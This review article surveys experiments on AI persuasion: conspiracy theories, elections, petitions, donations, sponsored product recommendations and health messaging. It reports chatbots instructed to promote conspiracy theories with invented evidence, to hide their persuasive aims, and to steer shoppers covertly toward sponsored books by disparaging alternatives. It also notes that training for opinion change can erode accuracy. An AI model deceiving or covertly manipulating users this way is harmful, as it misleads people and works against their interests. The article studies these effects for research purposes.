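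Comparisons between chatbots also give no sign that those making more false claims are more persuasive. In the election experiments, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate than those supporting their opponents. They shifted more votes in Canada but fewer in the United States and Poland. Among the three newer models that agreed to promote conspiracy theories, Claude had the smallest share of false claims and the largest effect. This is only weak evidence, because the candidates and models differed in many other ways.

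False claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones. In the contest with champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims was a better predictor of each group's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims (R² of 0.89 against 0.75), as we would expect if the inaccurate claims were also changing minds. However, the study did not randomly assign errors, so these are only associations.

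People also barely noticed the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up." False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A 14-minute conversation with dozens of claims leaves little time to check them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was badly wrong. Tools for verifying its answers made them more skeptical.

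### Is the tradeoff built in?

If false claims persuade no better than true ones, a model with enough true material should be able to persuade people without making false claims. Costello and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 818 people. They again had standard GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory, but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

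When the model argued against the theories, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as without the rule. When it argued for them, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the rule. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't argue for it, and often argued against it. In those conversations, belief fell by 14.4 points on average.

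Costello and colleagues attribute the smaller effect largely to these refusals, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of its effect without the rule. Weaker arguments would therefore explain about 4 of the 7 points lost, and refusals the other 3. The groups compared were recruited separately, and the team did not file a separate preregistration for this experiment.

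Being accurate therefore made the model only slightly less persuasive when the evidence supported its position, but considerably less persuasive when it did not. Other results also suggest that the tradeoff in the British experiments came from how developers and researchers had set up the models. Among the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained identically, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. In the contest with debaters, all the AI models were given the same instructions to provide information, yet some were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

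A developer can also build the restriction into the model. GPT-5.2 was allowed to invent evidence for conspiracy theories, but it tried to promote them in only 21% of conversations and argued against them in most of the others. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

But a developer who trains a model only to change minds has no reason to expect it to stay accurate. A reward model that learns from changes in opinion will seldom penalize a false claim if the people in the training data didn't notice it was false. The reward model in the British experiments reduced accuracy only slightly, but longer or more intensive training might reduce it further.

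Checking each claim would not fully solve the problem, because a model can also mislead people with true statements. A chatbot could truthfully say that aircraft sometimes release silver iodide to make rain, without adding that this has nothing to do with the trails behind airliners. When standard GPT-4o argued for a theory, it raised belief by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, almost as much as in its conversations overall.

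## Do people act on AI persuasion, and does the effect last?

People do act on AI persuasion, at least when the action is easy and they can take it right after the conversation. It is not clear that the conversations that change attitudes most also produce the most action. The effect on political attitudes fades to roughly a third of its initial size after a month, and to about a seventh after five to ten months.

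### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. Its two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, included 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant received one of eight petitions at random. The sponsors included the Electoral Reform Society, which wants seats in parliament to match how people vote, and Compassion in World Farming, which campaigns for better treatment of pigs.

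Participants rated their support for the petition from 1 to 7, then chatted with a model for about seven minutes. In most groups, the model tried to get them to sign and had been told not to reveal that aim. The control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Everyone then rated their support again.

The researchers first asked participants whether they wanted to sign the petition. Those who said yes then had to open a separate website, enter their first and last name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization, and click "Sign this petition." Anyone who gave up along the way counted as not having signed. The details went to the petition's own site, and the researchers kept no copy. This is a stricter test than asking for a promise. Many people in the 2019 charity conversations did not keep their promises.

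The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used different instructions, some newer models and two new petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in the six months between the experiments.

The team also measured what people did with money:

- In the first experiment, participants could give part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 to the petition's sponsor. The conversations raised the share of the bonus that they gave by 4.9 percentage points, or about 8 pence.
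- Participants could also raise money by clicking up to 100 times, at 3 pence per click. The conversations added 2.3 clicks, but this result depended on the petition about child poverty.
- At the end, participants could redirect money from the sponsor to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The conversations raised the share who stayed with the sponsor by 11.3 percentage points.
- In the second experiment, participants chose where to send 25 pence. The conversations raised the share who chose the sponsor by 6.1 percentage points.

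The models' instructions were to win signatures, so these gifts were a side effect.

No group in the experiments read only the petition and a request to sign it, so some of the gain in signatures may come from hearing about the cause and being asked to sign, rather than from anything an AI does especially well. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomized experiments on petitions and found that the effects in their own experiments were similar to, and often larger than, those of canvassing and message campaigns. But the experiments they reviewed varied a great deal, and street canvassers have to stop people on their way somewhere else.

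### Eight strategies

The second experiment compared eight sets of instructions, with about 1,000 people in each group.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Gain in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to sign | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Get agreement on values, then an intention, then a pledge | 20.6 |
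| Four others | See below | About 19 on average |
| Issue information | Give facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

The other four strategies were to arouse empathy and outrage, describe the participant as someone who acts on their values, have them imagine regretting doing nothing, and show what one person's action can achieve.

All eight strategies increased petition signatures, and the differences among them were larger than chance would explain. The combined strategy's lead over implementation intentions could be due to chance, but its lead over issue information is probably real. Still, the worst strategy produced more than two-thirds as many additional signatures as the best. The strategies differed far more in their effects on support for the petition, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a campaign seeking action may gain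 less from choosing the right technique than from getting people into the conversation.

### Attitudes and signatures did not move together

Issue information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, as in the earlier British experiments, but came last for signatures. In both of the team's experiments, a condition's effect on attitudes was at most weakly related to its effect on signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instructions) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

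Both correlations are imprecise because the first experiment had only fifteen conditions and the second only eight. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second, so a moderate positive relationship is possible in both. Each condition in the first experiment also had only about 430 people, so chance alone could shift its signing rate by 4 or 5 percentage points, and this noise pulls a correlation toward zero.

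Two other results support this finding. Across the same conditions, the amount people said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on their support for the petition (0.87 and 0.85), but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16), so the experiments could detect a very strong relationship despite having few conditions. The random assignment of instructions gives more direct evidence. In the first experiment, instructions to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the two raised signing by almost the same amount, about 12 and 13 percentage points.

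These correlations compare conditions, so individuals whose opinions improved may still have been more likely to sign than those whose opinions stayed the same. But the correlations do suggest that ranking models or prompts by attitude change may be a poor way to predict which would produce the most action.

### Persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters

One explanation is that conversations change some people's attitudes and prompt other people to act. In an invented example, 50 people support a petition and 50 oppose it. A conversation full of facts moves the opponents from 2 to 3 on the seven-point scale. Average support across the group rises by half a point, but the opponents still dislike the petition, so none of them sign. Another conversation changes no ratings but gets 20 supporters to sign. Measuring only attitudes would miss the second conversation's effect.

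Political scientists call changing people's attitudes persuasion and getting people who already agree to act mobilization. In the petition experiments, the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and the effects on behavior among those who had. Supporters had less room to move up the seven-point attitude scale, but a check by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that this limit does not explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the team had not committed to it in advance.

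The American election experiment showed a similar split. Chatbots moved opponents' candidate preferences more than supporters', but they raised only supporters' stated likelihood of voting. Lin and colleagues found that this mobilizing effect came mostly from people who were not already certain to vote. In this group, talking to their own candidate's chatbot instead of the other side's raised stated likelihood of voting by 4.0 points on a 100-point scale for Trump supporters and 5.2 points for Harris supporters. Among people who had started at 100, the difference was less than 1 point for both. The chatbots did not reliably mobilize supporters elsewhere. In Canada there was no significant overall effect for either candidate, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to say they would vote. These results also measure stated intentions, and saying you will vote takes less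 effort than going to a polling station.

### Raising money for Save the Children

The contest between AI and expert humans included a separate experiment on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about a neutral topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

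Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. The interval for the difference runs from 11.3 to 18.1 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave. Donors who talked to Claude gave an average of 12.9 pence more than donors who talked to a canvasser.

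Unlike the 2020 test of the donation chatbot, this experiment had a control group. But the money was a small windfall from the researchers. Persuading someone to make a monthly payment from their own bank account, as street fundraisers often try to do, is much harder.

Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which complicates the idea that information doesn't lead to action. Someone who already cares about child poverty may have more reason to donate after learning what 50 pence buys than after hearing how bad the problem is. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it tested only one set of instructions. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven techniques the team asked about, including some its instructions did not mention, such as helping them plan how to act. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who feel convinced may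 rate everything about their conversation partner more highly.

### How much of the effect remains

An action taken at the end of a conversation counts even if the person later changes their mind. But an election may be days or months after the conversation, so the person could change their mind before voting.

The table compares follow-up measurements taken after people talked to an AI. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which has the shortest follow-up, tested whether these conversations could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The other rows give effects in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

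| Study | Outcome | Delay | Effect at first, then later | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 14 days | 0.19, then 0.19 (the study's own scale) | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British experiments, first conversation | Policy attitudes | 1 month | 8.8, then 3.2 | 36% |
| The same, second conversation | Policy attitudes | 1 month | 9.0, then 3.8 | 42% |
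| The same, static message | Policy attitudes | 1 month | 6.1, then 3.0 | 50% |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Candidate preference | Over 1 month | 2.9, then about 1 | 34% |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | No detectable fading | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest with experts, AI | Policy attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 12.9, then 1.9 | 14% |
| The same, human persuaders | Policy attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 7.3, then 0.4 (could be chance) | 5% |

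Some of these shares are very uncertain. The humility study followed 400 people, and its interval includes a loss of about half the effect within the 14 days.

In the British experiments, the static message surprisingly had nearly the same effect after a month as the first conversation. The gap between them is unlikely to have narrowed by chance (P = 0.02), although the one-month estimate for the message is imprecise. The advantage of conversation may therefore be mostly short-lived, at least for GPT-4o in late 2024.

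*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) takes the American result as evidence against the criticism that the shifts were volatile and inconsequential. That evidence is weaker than the estimate that 34% of the effect remained after a month suggests. Lin and colleagues got this estimate by checking whether the people whose preferences had moved most during the conversation were still the furthest from their starting point a month later. This method can detect smaller lasting effects than a comparison between people who talked to opposing chatbots, and the team's simulations showed that it recovers the right answer under their assumptions. But the experiment did not randomize how far each person moved, so the estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else caused both the early and the later change. When the team compared the two groups directly, 26% of the original difference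 in candidate preference remained, which could have been due to chance.

### What dropout does to these figures

Researchers can measure a lasting effect only in people who answer the second survey. If those people were easier to persuade to begin with, comparing their later attitudes with everyone's immediate attitudes would hide some of the fading. Both teams led by Hackenburg avoided this by calculating both the early and late effects from people who answered both surveys.

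This still leaves out the people who did not come back. One cautious approach is to assume that they all reverted to their original views. In the American election experiment, 16% of participants did not come back, and this assumption lowers the share retained from 34% to about 25%. In the contest with experts, about 31% did not come back, and the same assumption would reduce AI's 14% to roughly 10%. The assumption is probably too pessimistic, since people also skip surveys because they are busy or have left the recruitment website.

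In the contest with experts, AI's remaining 1.5-point lead over the human persuaders persisted when the team accounted for differences in who returned. The team had not preregistered this follow-up.

### Why longer gaps give lower numbers

The longer the gap before the follow-up, the more people forget and the more they hear from other sources, including the other side. A short gap may also make an effect seem to last longer than it does, because some people remember their last answer and repeat it to be consistent, which few could do after ten months.

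The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If it shrank to 36% of its size every month, less than 1% would remain after five months, but in the contest with experts, 14% remained after a median of ten months. The comparison is rough because the 36% and 14% figures come from projects that used different models and issues, but it suggests that researchers cannot predict a ten-month effect by extending a one-month trend.

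The delay cannot explain why the conspiracy conversations had a more lasting effect than the political ones. Perhaps people who learn that a piece of evidence is false have little reason to believe it again, while people with a view on immigration keep hearing new arguments from both sides.

It is also unclear whether AI's effects fade more slowly than those of human persuaders. The 14% and 5% in the table suggest they do, but the interval for the human effect reaches 1.9 points, about a quarter of the humans' initial effect. Human persuasion can also last longer than it did here, since the doorstep conversations about immigration still had an effect after at least four months.

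Donations followed the same pattern as attitudes. About four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and asked how much they wanted to donate. Neither the earlier conversations with Claude nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. A charity that wanted a second gift would probably have to repeat its appeal, but the researchers did not test whether a second conversation would work as well as the first.

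## How well does AI sell products and promote health?

A chatbot told to promote particular products can strongly influence which one a shopper picks, and AI customer service can raise a retailer's sales. AI-written advertising has shown small gains or none. AI also makes people more willing to get vaccinated or screened, but official leaflets can work just as well. Few trials have measured whether people then get the vaccine or screening.

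### Clicks and purchases

Advertisers often judge an advertisement by its click rate, which is usually low. If 1% of viewers click on an advertisement and an AI-written version raises that rate by 20%, the new rate is 1.2%, so a thousand views produce 12 clicks instead of 10.

Sales are even rarer than clicks. If one in 20 people who click buys, 10,000 views produce five sales with the original advertisement and six with the AI version. To have an 80% chance of detecting the differences between the versions, a test would need about 43,000 views per version for clicks and 860,000 for sales. This gives researchers a reason to measure only clicks, even though an advertisement can attract curious people who never buy.

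Some studies don't even measure clicks. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) showed people an AI-made advertisement next to a human-made one and asked which they preferred. Their choice had no consequences for them, and people at home rarely see two versions of an advertisement side by side.

### Seven experiments at an online retailer

The best evidence on sales comes from *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed seven field experiments that a large international online retailer ran between September 2023 and June 2024. In each, the company randomly assigned customers or products to its usual system or to a version with generative AI. The table shows the five experiments with detailed sales data.

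| What the AI did | What the control group got | Sample | Share who bought without AI | Change in that share (percentage points) | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | A notice that no service was available | 44,614 customers | 6.0% | +1.3 | +16.3% |
| Interpreted and translated searches | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers | 8.8% | +0.10 | +2.9% |
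| Wrote product descriptions | Human descriptions, or none | 4.8 million customers | 4.4% | +0.06 | +2.1% |
| Wrote phone notifications | Human notifications | 13.7 million customers | 0.16% | +0.005 | +1.6% (could be chance) |
| Rewrote titles of Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | 0.39% of products sold | −0.009 (could be chance) | −4.5% (could be chance) |

The chatbot had the largest effect, 16.3%, but that was relative to no service at all. When Fang and colleagues compared it with the retailer's human agents, it did about as well. Customers who got the chatbot with a human as backup spent 11.5% more than those who got only humans, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.1). Much of the chatbot's effect may therefore come from answering customers' questions, which human agents could also have done if the company had hired enough of them.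 The company did not share the conversations, so Fang and colleagues could not separate the effect of useful information from that of persuasion.

The phone notifications are closer to ordinary advertising. The retailer's staff had written about 2,000 of them, and the AI wrote nearly 2.7 million variants. Assigning customers to the AI system produced about five extra buyers per 100,000. Only about 40% of the assigned customers received AI-written notifications, so the effect on those who did may have been closer to 12 extra buyers per 100,000.

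Across the experiments, AI led more people to buy but did not make buyers spend more. Customers did not return more of what they bought, and returns fell by 11.4% in the notification experiment. This suggests that the AI did not push people into purchases they regretted, although some may have kept unwanted goods because returning them was too much trouble. One of the researchers had worked for the retailer and two had consulted for it.

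### When an algorithm chooses the audience

The result for Google advertisements is harder to interpret because Google decides which advertisements people see. Advertisements with AI-written titles received fewer views as well as fewer clicks. Fang and colleagues suggest that the AI left out popular search terms, or that Google's system ranked the AI-written titles lower. Either could reduce sales even if shoppers liked the new titles as much as the old ones.

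Advertising tests on social media platforms have a similar problem. A company can randomly divide users into two groups and assign each a different version of an advertisement, but the platform's algorithm then shows it to the people in each group who seem most likely to respond. The people who see the two versions may therefore differ, even though the original groups were alike.

For example, suppose young people click on a shoe advertisement 2% of the time and older people 0.5%, whichever version they see (the figures are invented). The algorithm shows version A to an audience that is 80% young and version B to one that is 40% young:

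- Version A: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 1.7%
- Version B: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 1.1%

Version A looks about 55% better, but the two are equally persuasive.

One response is to test many advertisements at once. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared advertisements by human teams and human-AI teams on the platform X, sampling evenly across ten levels of predicted clicks. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) used 1,152 advertisements by human-AI teams. Using many advertisements reduces the influence of any one advertisement's unusual audience. But if the platform's algorithm tends to show AI-assisted advertisements to a particular kind of person, averaging will not remove that difference in audience. Such tests measure how well advertisements do on X, including the effect of the platform's choice of audience, rather than how persuasive they would be to the same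 people.

### Steering shoppers toward a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) avoided this problem in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* by building their own shop. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 real titles, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. The team randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, usually without telling the participants. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

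| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

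Each participant's score is the share of the products they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The detection score is the average of these scores across participants.

If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Moving from a search page to a neutral chatbot did not clearly change the share who picked one, but telling the chatbot to persuade raised it by 34 percentage points. The models' arguments therefore mattered far more than the chat format.

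The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect, but judging by the standard errors, they could have reduced it by anywhere from zero to 12 percentage points. This comparison is also weaker than the others because the team ran the labeled version a few weeks later, in a second experiment.

Besides praising the sponsored books, the chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about each one than about the alternatives and often included warnings about the alternatives. A chatbot might call a sponsored thriller "perfect for your long commute" and say that another thriller "may feel slow to some readers" (an invented example). People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot criticized the alternatives more. But the amount of criticism was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the choice.

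Hackenburg and colleagues cite this study as evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases, but the participants did not spend their own money. After choosing a book, they could swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% in each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups, so the chatbots changed which book people chose without making them value it more. Sponsors would still benefit. If 35% of people kept their book whatever they had chosen, about 21 of every 100 shoppers would keep a sponsored book after using the persuasive chatbot, compared with 8 after using the search page.

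Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots and by 1 percentage point in the search group. The team takes this to mean that most people were genuinely convinced. But participants had not yet read the books, so they could not tell whether the chatbot's advice was good. Shoppers may be harder to steer when a mistake would cost them hundreds of dollars.

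These experiments and the fundraising contest in which Claude beat professional canvassers all took place in text, so they do not show how well AI would sell products over the phone.

### From rated messages to intentions

Early research on AI and health mostly studied single messages. In 2023, Karinshak and colleagues compared vaccine messages written by GPT-3 with messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). GPT-3's messages did better, as Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) recount in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*. But Karinshak and colleagues relied on readers' reactions to the messages.

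Sehgal and colleagues' trial measured intentions. They recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group read an unrelated short story, and the second a medical journal's guide for patients. The third read a single message that GPT-4.1 had tailored to their age and gender, and the fourth talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that used motivational interviewing. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on the task.

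Participants rated how likely they were to take a stool test within a year on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with the short story, the guide raised this rating by 7.5 points, the AI message by 12.9 and the chatbot by 13.8. Both AI versions did significantly better than the guide. For colonoscopy, a more invasive test, they did better than the short story but not the guide.

The chatbot had no clear advantage over the single message, although people spent an average of three minutes longer with it. The trial could not rule out a modest difference, because the interval for stool tests runs from 3 points in favor of the message to nearly 5 in favor of the chatbot. Still, a clinic could send the message to thousands of patients without having to persuade any of them to start a conversation.

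### Chatbots against official leaflets

In a second trial, official health materials did at least as well as AI. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. None of the parents knew their child to be vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical and other cancers.

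The parents read their own government's leaflet, talked to one of two GPT-4o chatbots or received no message. Those who read a leaflet or talked to a chatbot spent at least three minutes doing so. The researchers gave both chatbots each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, and one chatbot had to keep its replies to three sentences.

| Compared with no message | Words, on average | Immediate effect on intention (standard deviations) | Effect after 45 days |
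|---|---|---|---|
| Government leaflet | 589 to 680, depending on country | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Standard chatbot | 821 | 0.48 | Not detectable |
| Chatbot with short replies | 373 | 0.33 | Not detectable |

As in the political experiments, the chatbot that wrote more had the larger estimated effect, but the two chatbots' intervals overlap. In the two chatbot groups, 72 parents started the session but never gave a final answer, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically.

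None of the groups that received a message reported more vaccinations than the parents who received none. This is weak evidence that the messages had no effect on behavior, because the trial had only about 220 parents per group. About 9% of the parents who answered the last survey said their child had been vaccinated, and a message would have had to roughly double that rate for the trial to have a good chance of detecting its effect. Parents in the chatbot and leaflet groups were also no more likely to click on a link for booking a vaccination, though clicking takes much less effort than getting a child vaccinated.

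Another American trial found that a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions more than a CDC brochure did. But Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure. An AI conversation may beat a leaflet partly because it holds people's attention for longer. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

### More vaccinations without a change in willingness

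The strongest evidence that a chatbot can increase vaccination comes from China. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes to a chatbot or to the usual local health promotion. The chatbot used GPT-4 and a database of information that health experts had checked. The final analysis covered 2,671 parents of girls mostly aged 12 to 15.

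After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked a vaccination or had their daughter vaccinated, compared with 1.8% in the control group, a difference of about one family in 19. Most had only booked, and parents reported the bookings themselves. Official records showed 17 vaccinated girls in the chatbot group and one in the control group. The vaccine most parents wanted was in short supply, and families had to pay for it.

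The chatbot did not change parents' willingness to vaccinate. About 72% to 74% in each group were already willing at the start, so many may have needed practical help more than persuasion. The chatbot answered questions about prices, clinics and appointments, and 49% of parents in its group consulted a health professional, compared with 18% in the control group.

The trial does not show how much of the increase came from the conversations. Every four days, coordinators reminded parents in the chatbot group to use the chatbot, but the control group got no equivalent reminder. A reminder with a link to a leaflet might also have prompted some parents to book. The typical session lasted only about three minutes, the minimum in Sehgal and colleagues' trial.

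### Smoking, exercise and diet

Much of the newer research on quitting smoking either does not test AI alone or is too small to show an effect. NAQC's *Newsroom*, a research news page for quit-smoking helplines, describes a 2026 trial of 590 people who had recently quit. Tests confirmed that 45.9% of those who received chat support were not smoking after six months, compared with 35.5% of the control group. But according to *Pharmacy Daily*, the support came from a live counselor as well as a chatbot, while the control group received eight text messages.

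In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot on only 23 smokers, mainly to see whether people would use it. A larger trial, with 998 smokers and 12 weeks of support from a language model, was due to start in June 2026, according to the trial-tracking website Syfrah.

Chemical tests are especially useful in studies of quitting smoking because people overstate how well they did. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults*, a trial of smartphone apps, 129 participants said they had not smoked for a week, but tests confirmed this for only 60.

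Exercise is easier to record because phones count steps. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* followed 7,711 people, some of whom used a program that learned from experience how to encourage them. The program was not a conversational chatbot. In the first month, its users' daily average rose by 676 steps and the control group's rose by 390, so the program's effect was about 286 steps a day, or three minutes of walking. The effect fell to about 201 steps in the second month.

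Trials of language-model coaches have been much smaller. *Bloom* (2025) compared an exercise app with and without an AI coach for four weeks, but its 54 participants were too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025), Bak, Quan and colleagues found that people had stronger intentions to change their diet after talking to an AI counselor, but their knowledge and perceptions stayed the same.

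### What each field measures well

Retailers have complete records of what people buy and enough customers to detect tiny effects. They know much less about why people buy and whether the purchase was good for them. Returns and ratings help a little, but a customer may be satisfied with a book without knowing that a better one was available. Companies also choose which systems to test and which data to share, and they often compare AI with whatever they used before, which may have been no system at all.

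Health researchers are more likely to compare AI with the best existing alternative and to check whether its effect lasts. Their main weakness is in measuring behavior. If 9% of parents would vaccinate anyway, a trial needs about 3,500 parents per group to detect a rise to 11%. Each group would be nearly three times the size of Sehgal and colleagues' entire HPV trial, but far smaller than the retailer's chatbot experiment. A health service that already sends reminders to hundreds of thousands of families could randomly vary their content and check the results in its own vaccination records.

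## Who is persuaded most, and does knowing it is AI help?

AI persuades most kinds of people, and researchers have found few traits that reliably make people resistant. People who start out opposed usually change their views most, partly because they have the most room to change. Telling people they are talking to an AI makes little difference, but telling them it is trying to change their minds can weaken its effect on political attitudes considerably, perhaps by half.

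### Why susceptibility is hard to measure

A moderator is a characteristic, such as age, that makes an effect larger or smaller. Detecting one takes far more people than measuring an average effect. Suppose a study has just enough participants to detect an average persuasive effect of 2 points, and the researchers want to know whether AI persuades men and women differently. The margin of error for the difference is twice as wide as for the average effect, because each sex supplies only half of the data and the difference combines the errors of both estimates. The study would therefore need four times as many people to detect a 2-point difference, and 16 times as many to detect a 1-point difference. Under the sample-size assumptions used earlier, the average effect needs about 880 people per group, the 2-point difference 3,500 and the 1-point difference 14,000.

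Researchers who test many traits also risk false positives. If they run independent tests on 14 traits and none of them matters, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

People can also seem easier to persuade because they start further from the position being argued for. If a chatbot moves everyone a tenth of the way from their starting point to full agreement at 100, someone who starts at 20 gains 8 points and someone who starts at 80 gains 2. When the chatbot argues for higher taxes, most of the people starting at 20 will be conservatives, so conservatives will seem four times as easy to persuade as progressives. When it argues for lower taxes, progressives will seem easier to persuade.

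Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI advisor that argued for one of two possible answers. In one experiment, people who had disagreed with the advisor moved 53 points toward its answer on a confidence scale, while those who had already agreed moved 8 points away. The team had picked questions that participants felt sure about, so those who agreed had little room to become more confident, and any new doubt counted as a move away.

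### Which traits seem to matter

In their contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues divided the people being persuaded in 14 ways, using demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which produced 49 subgroups. AI was significantly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of them, by 3.3 to 9.0 points.

After the team corrected for the number of tests, the only characteristics that clearly changed the size of AI's lead were the persuadee's initial attitude and knowledge of the issue. AI led by 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement (the 25th percentile) and by 3.7 among people with fairly high agreement (the 75th). This may partly be because people who agreed less at the start had more room to move. AI led by 7.0 points among less informed people and by 5.4 among better informed ones.

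These figures measure how much more persuasive AI is than humans, rather than how persuasive AI is by itself. If some people are easier for anyone to persuade, AI and human persuaders will both do better with them, and AI's lead may not change.

Knowing more about a subject may not protect people much from AI persuasion. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who considered themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers, but the AI changed their minds just as often. Party affiliation doesn't seem to protect people much either. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. When participants saw no message about bias beforehand, ChatGPT weakened these beliefs among both Democrats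 and Republicans.

Trust in AI may be a better predictor of who is persuaded. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which AI had less effect on people who distrusted it. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 770 Italians who each had four weekly conversations about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of how much people said their opinion had changed. Age mattered little for this outcome, although older people found the AI more human.

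The title of the Italian paper overstates the study's findings. The study had no control group, and participants estimated how much their own opinions had changed, so those who like AI may simply have given it more credit. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations, and those who found the AI unconvincing may have been more likely to drop out.

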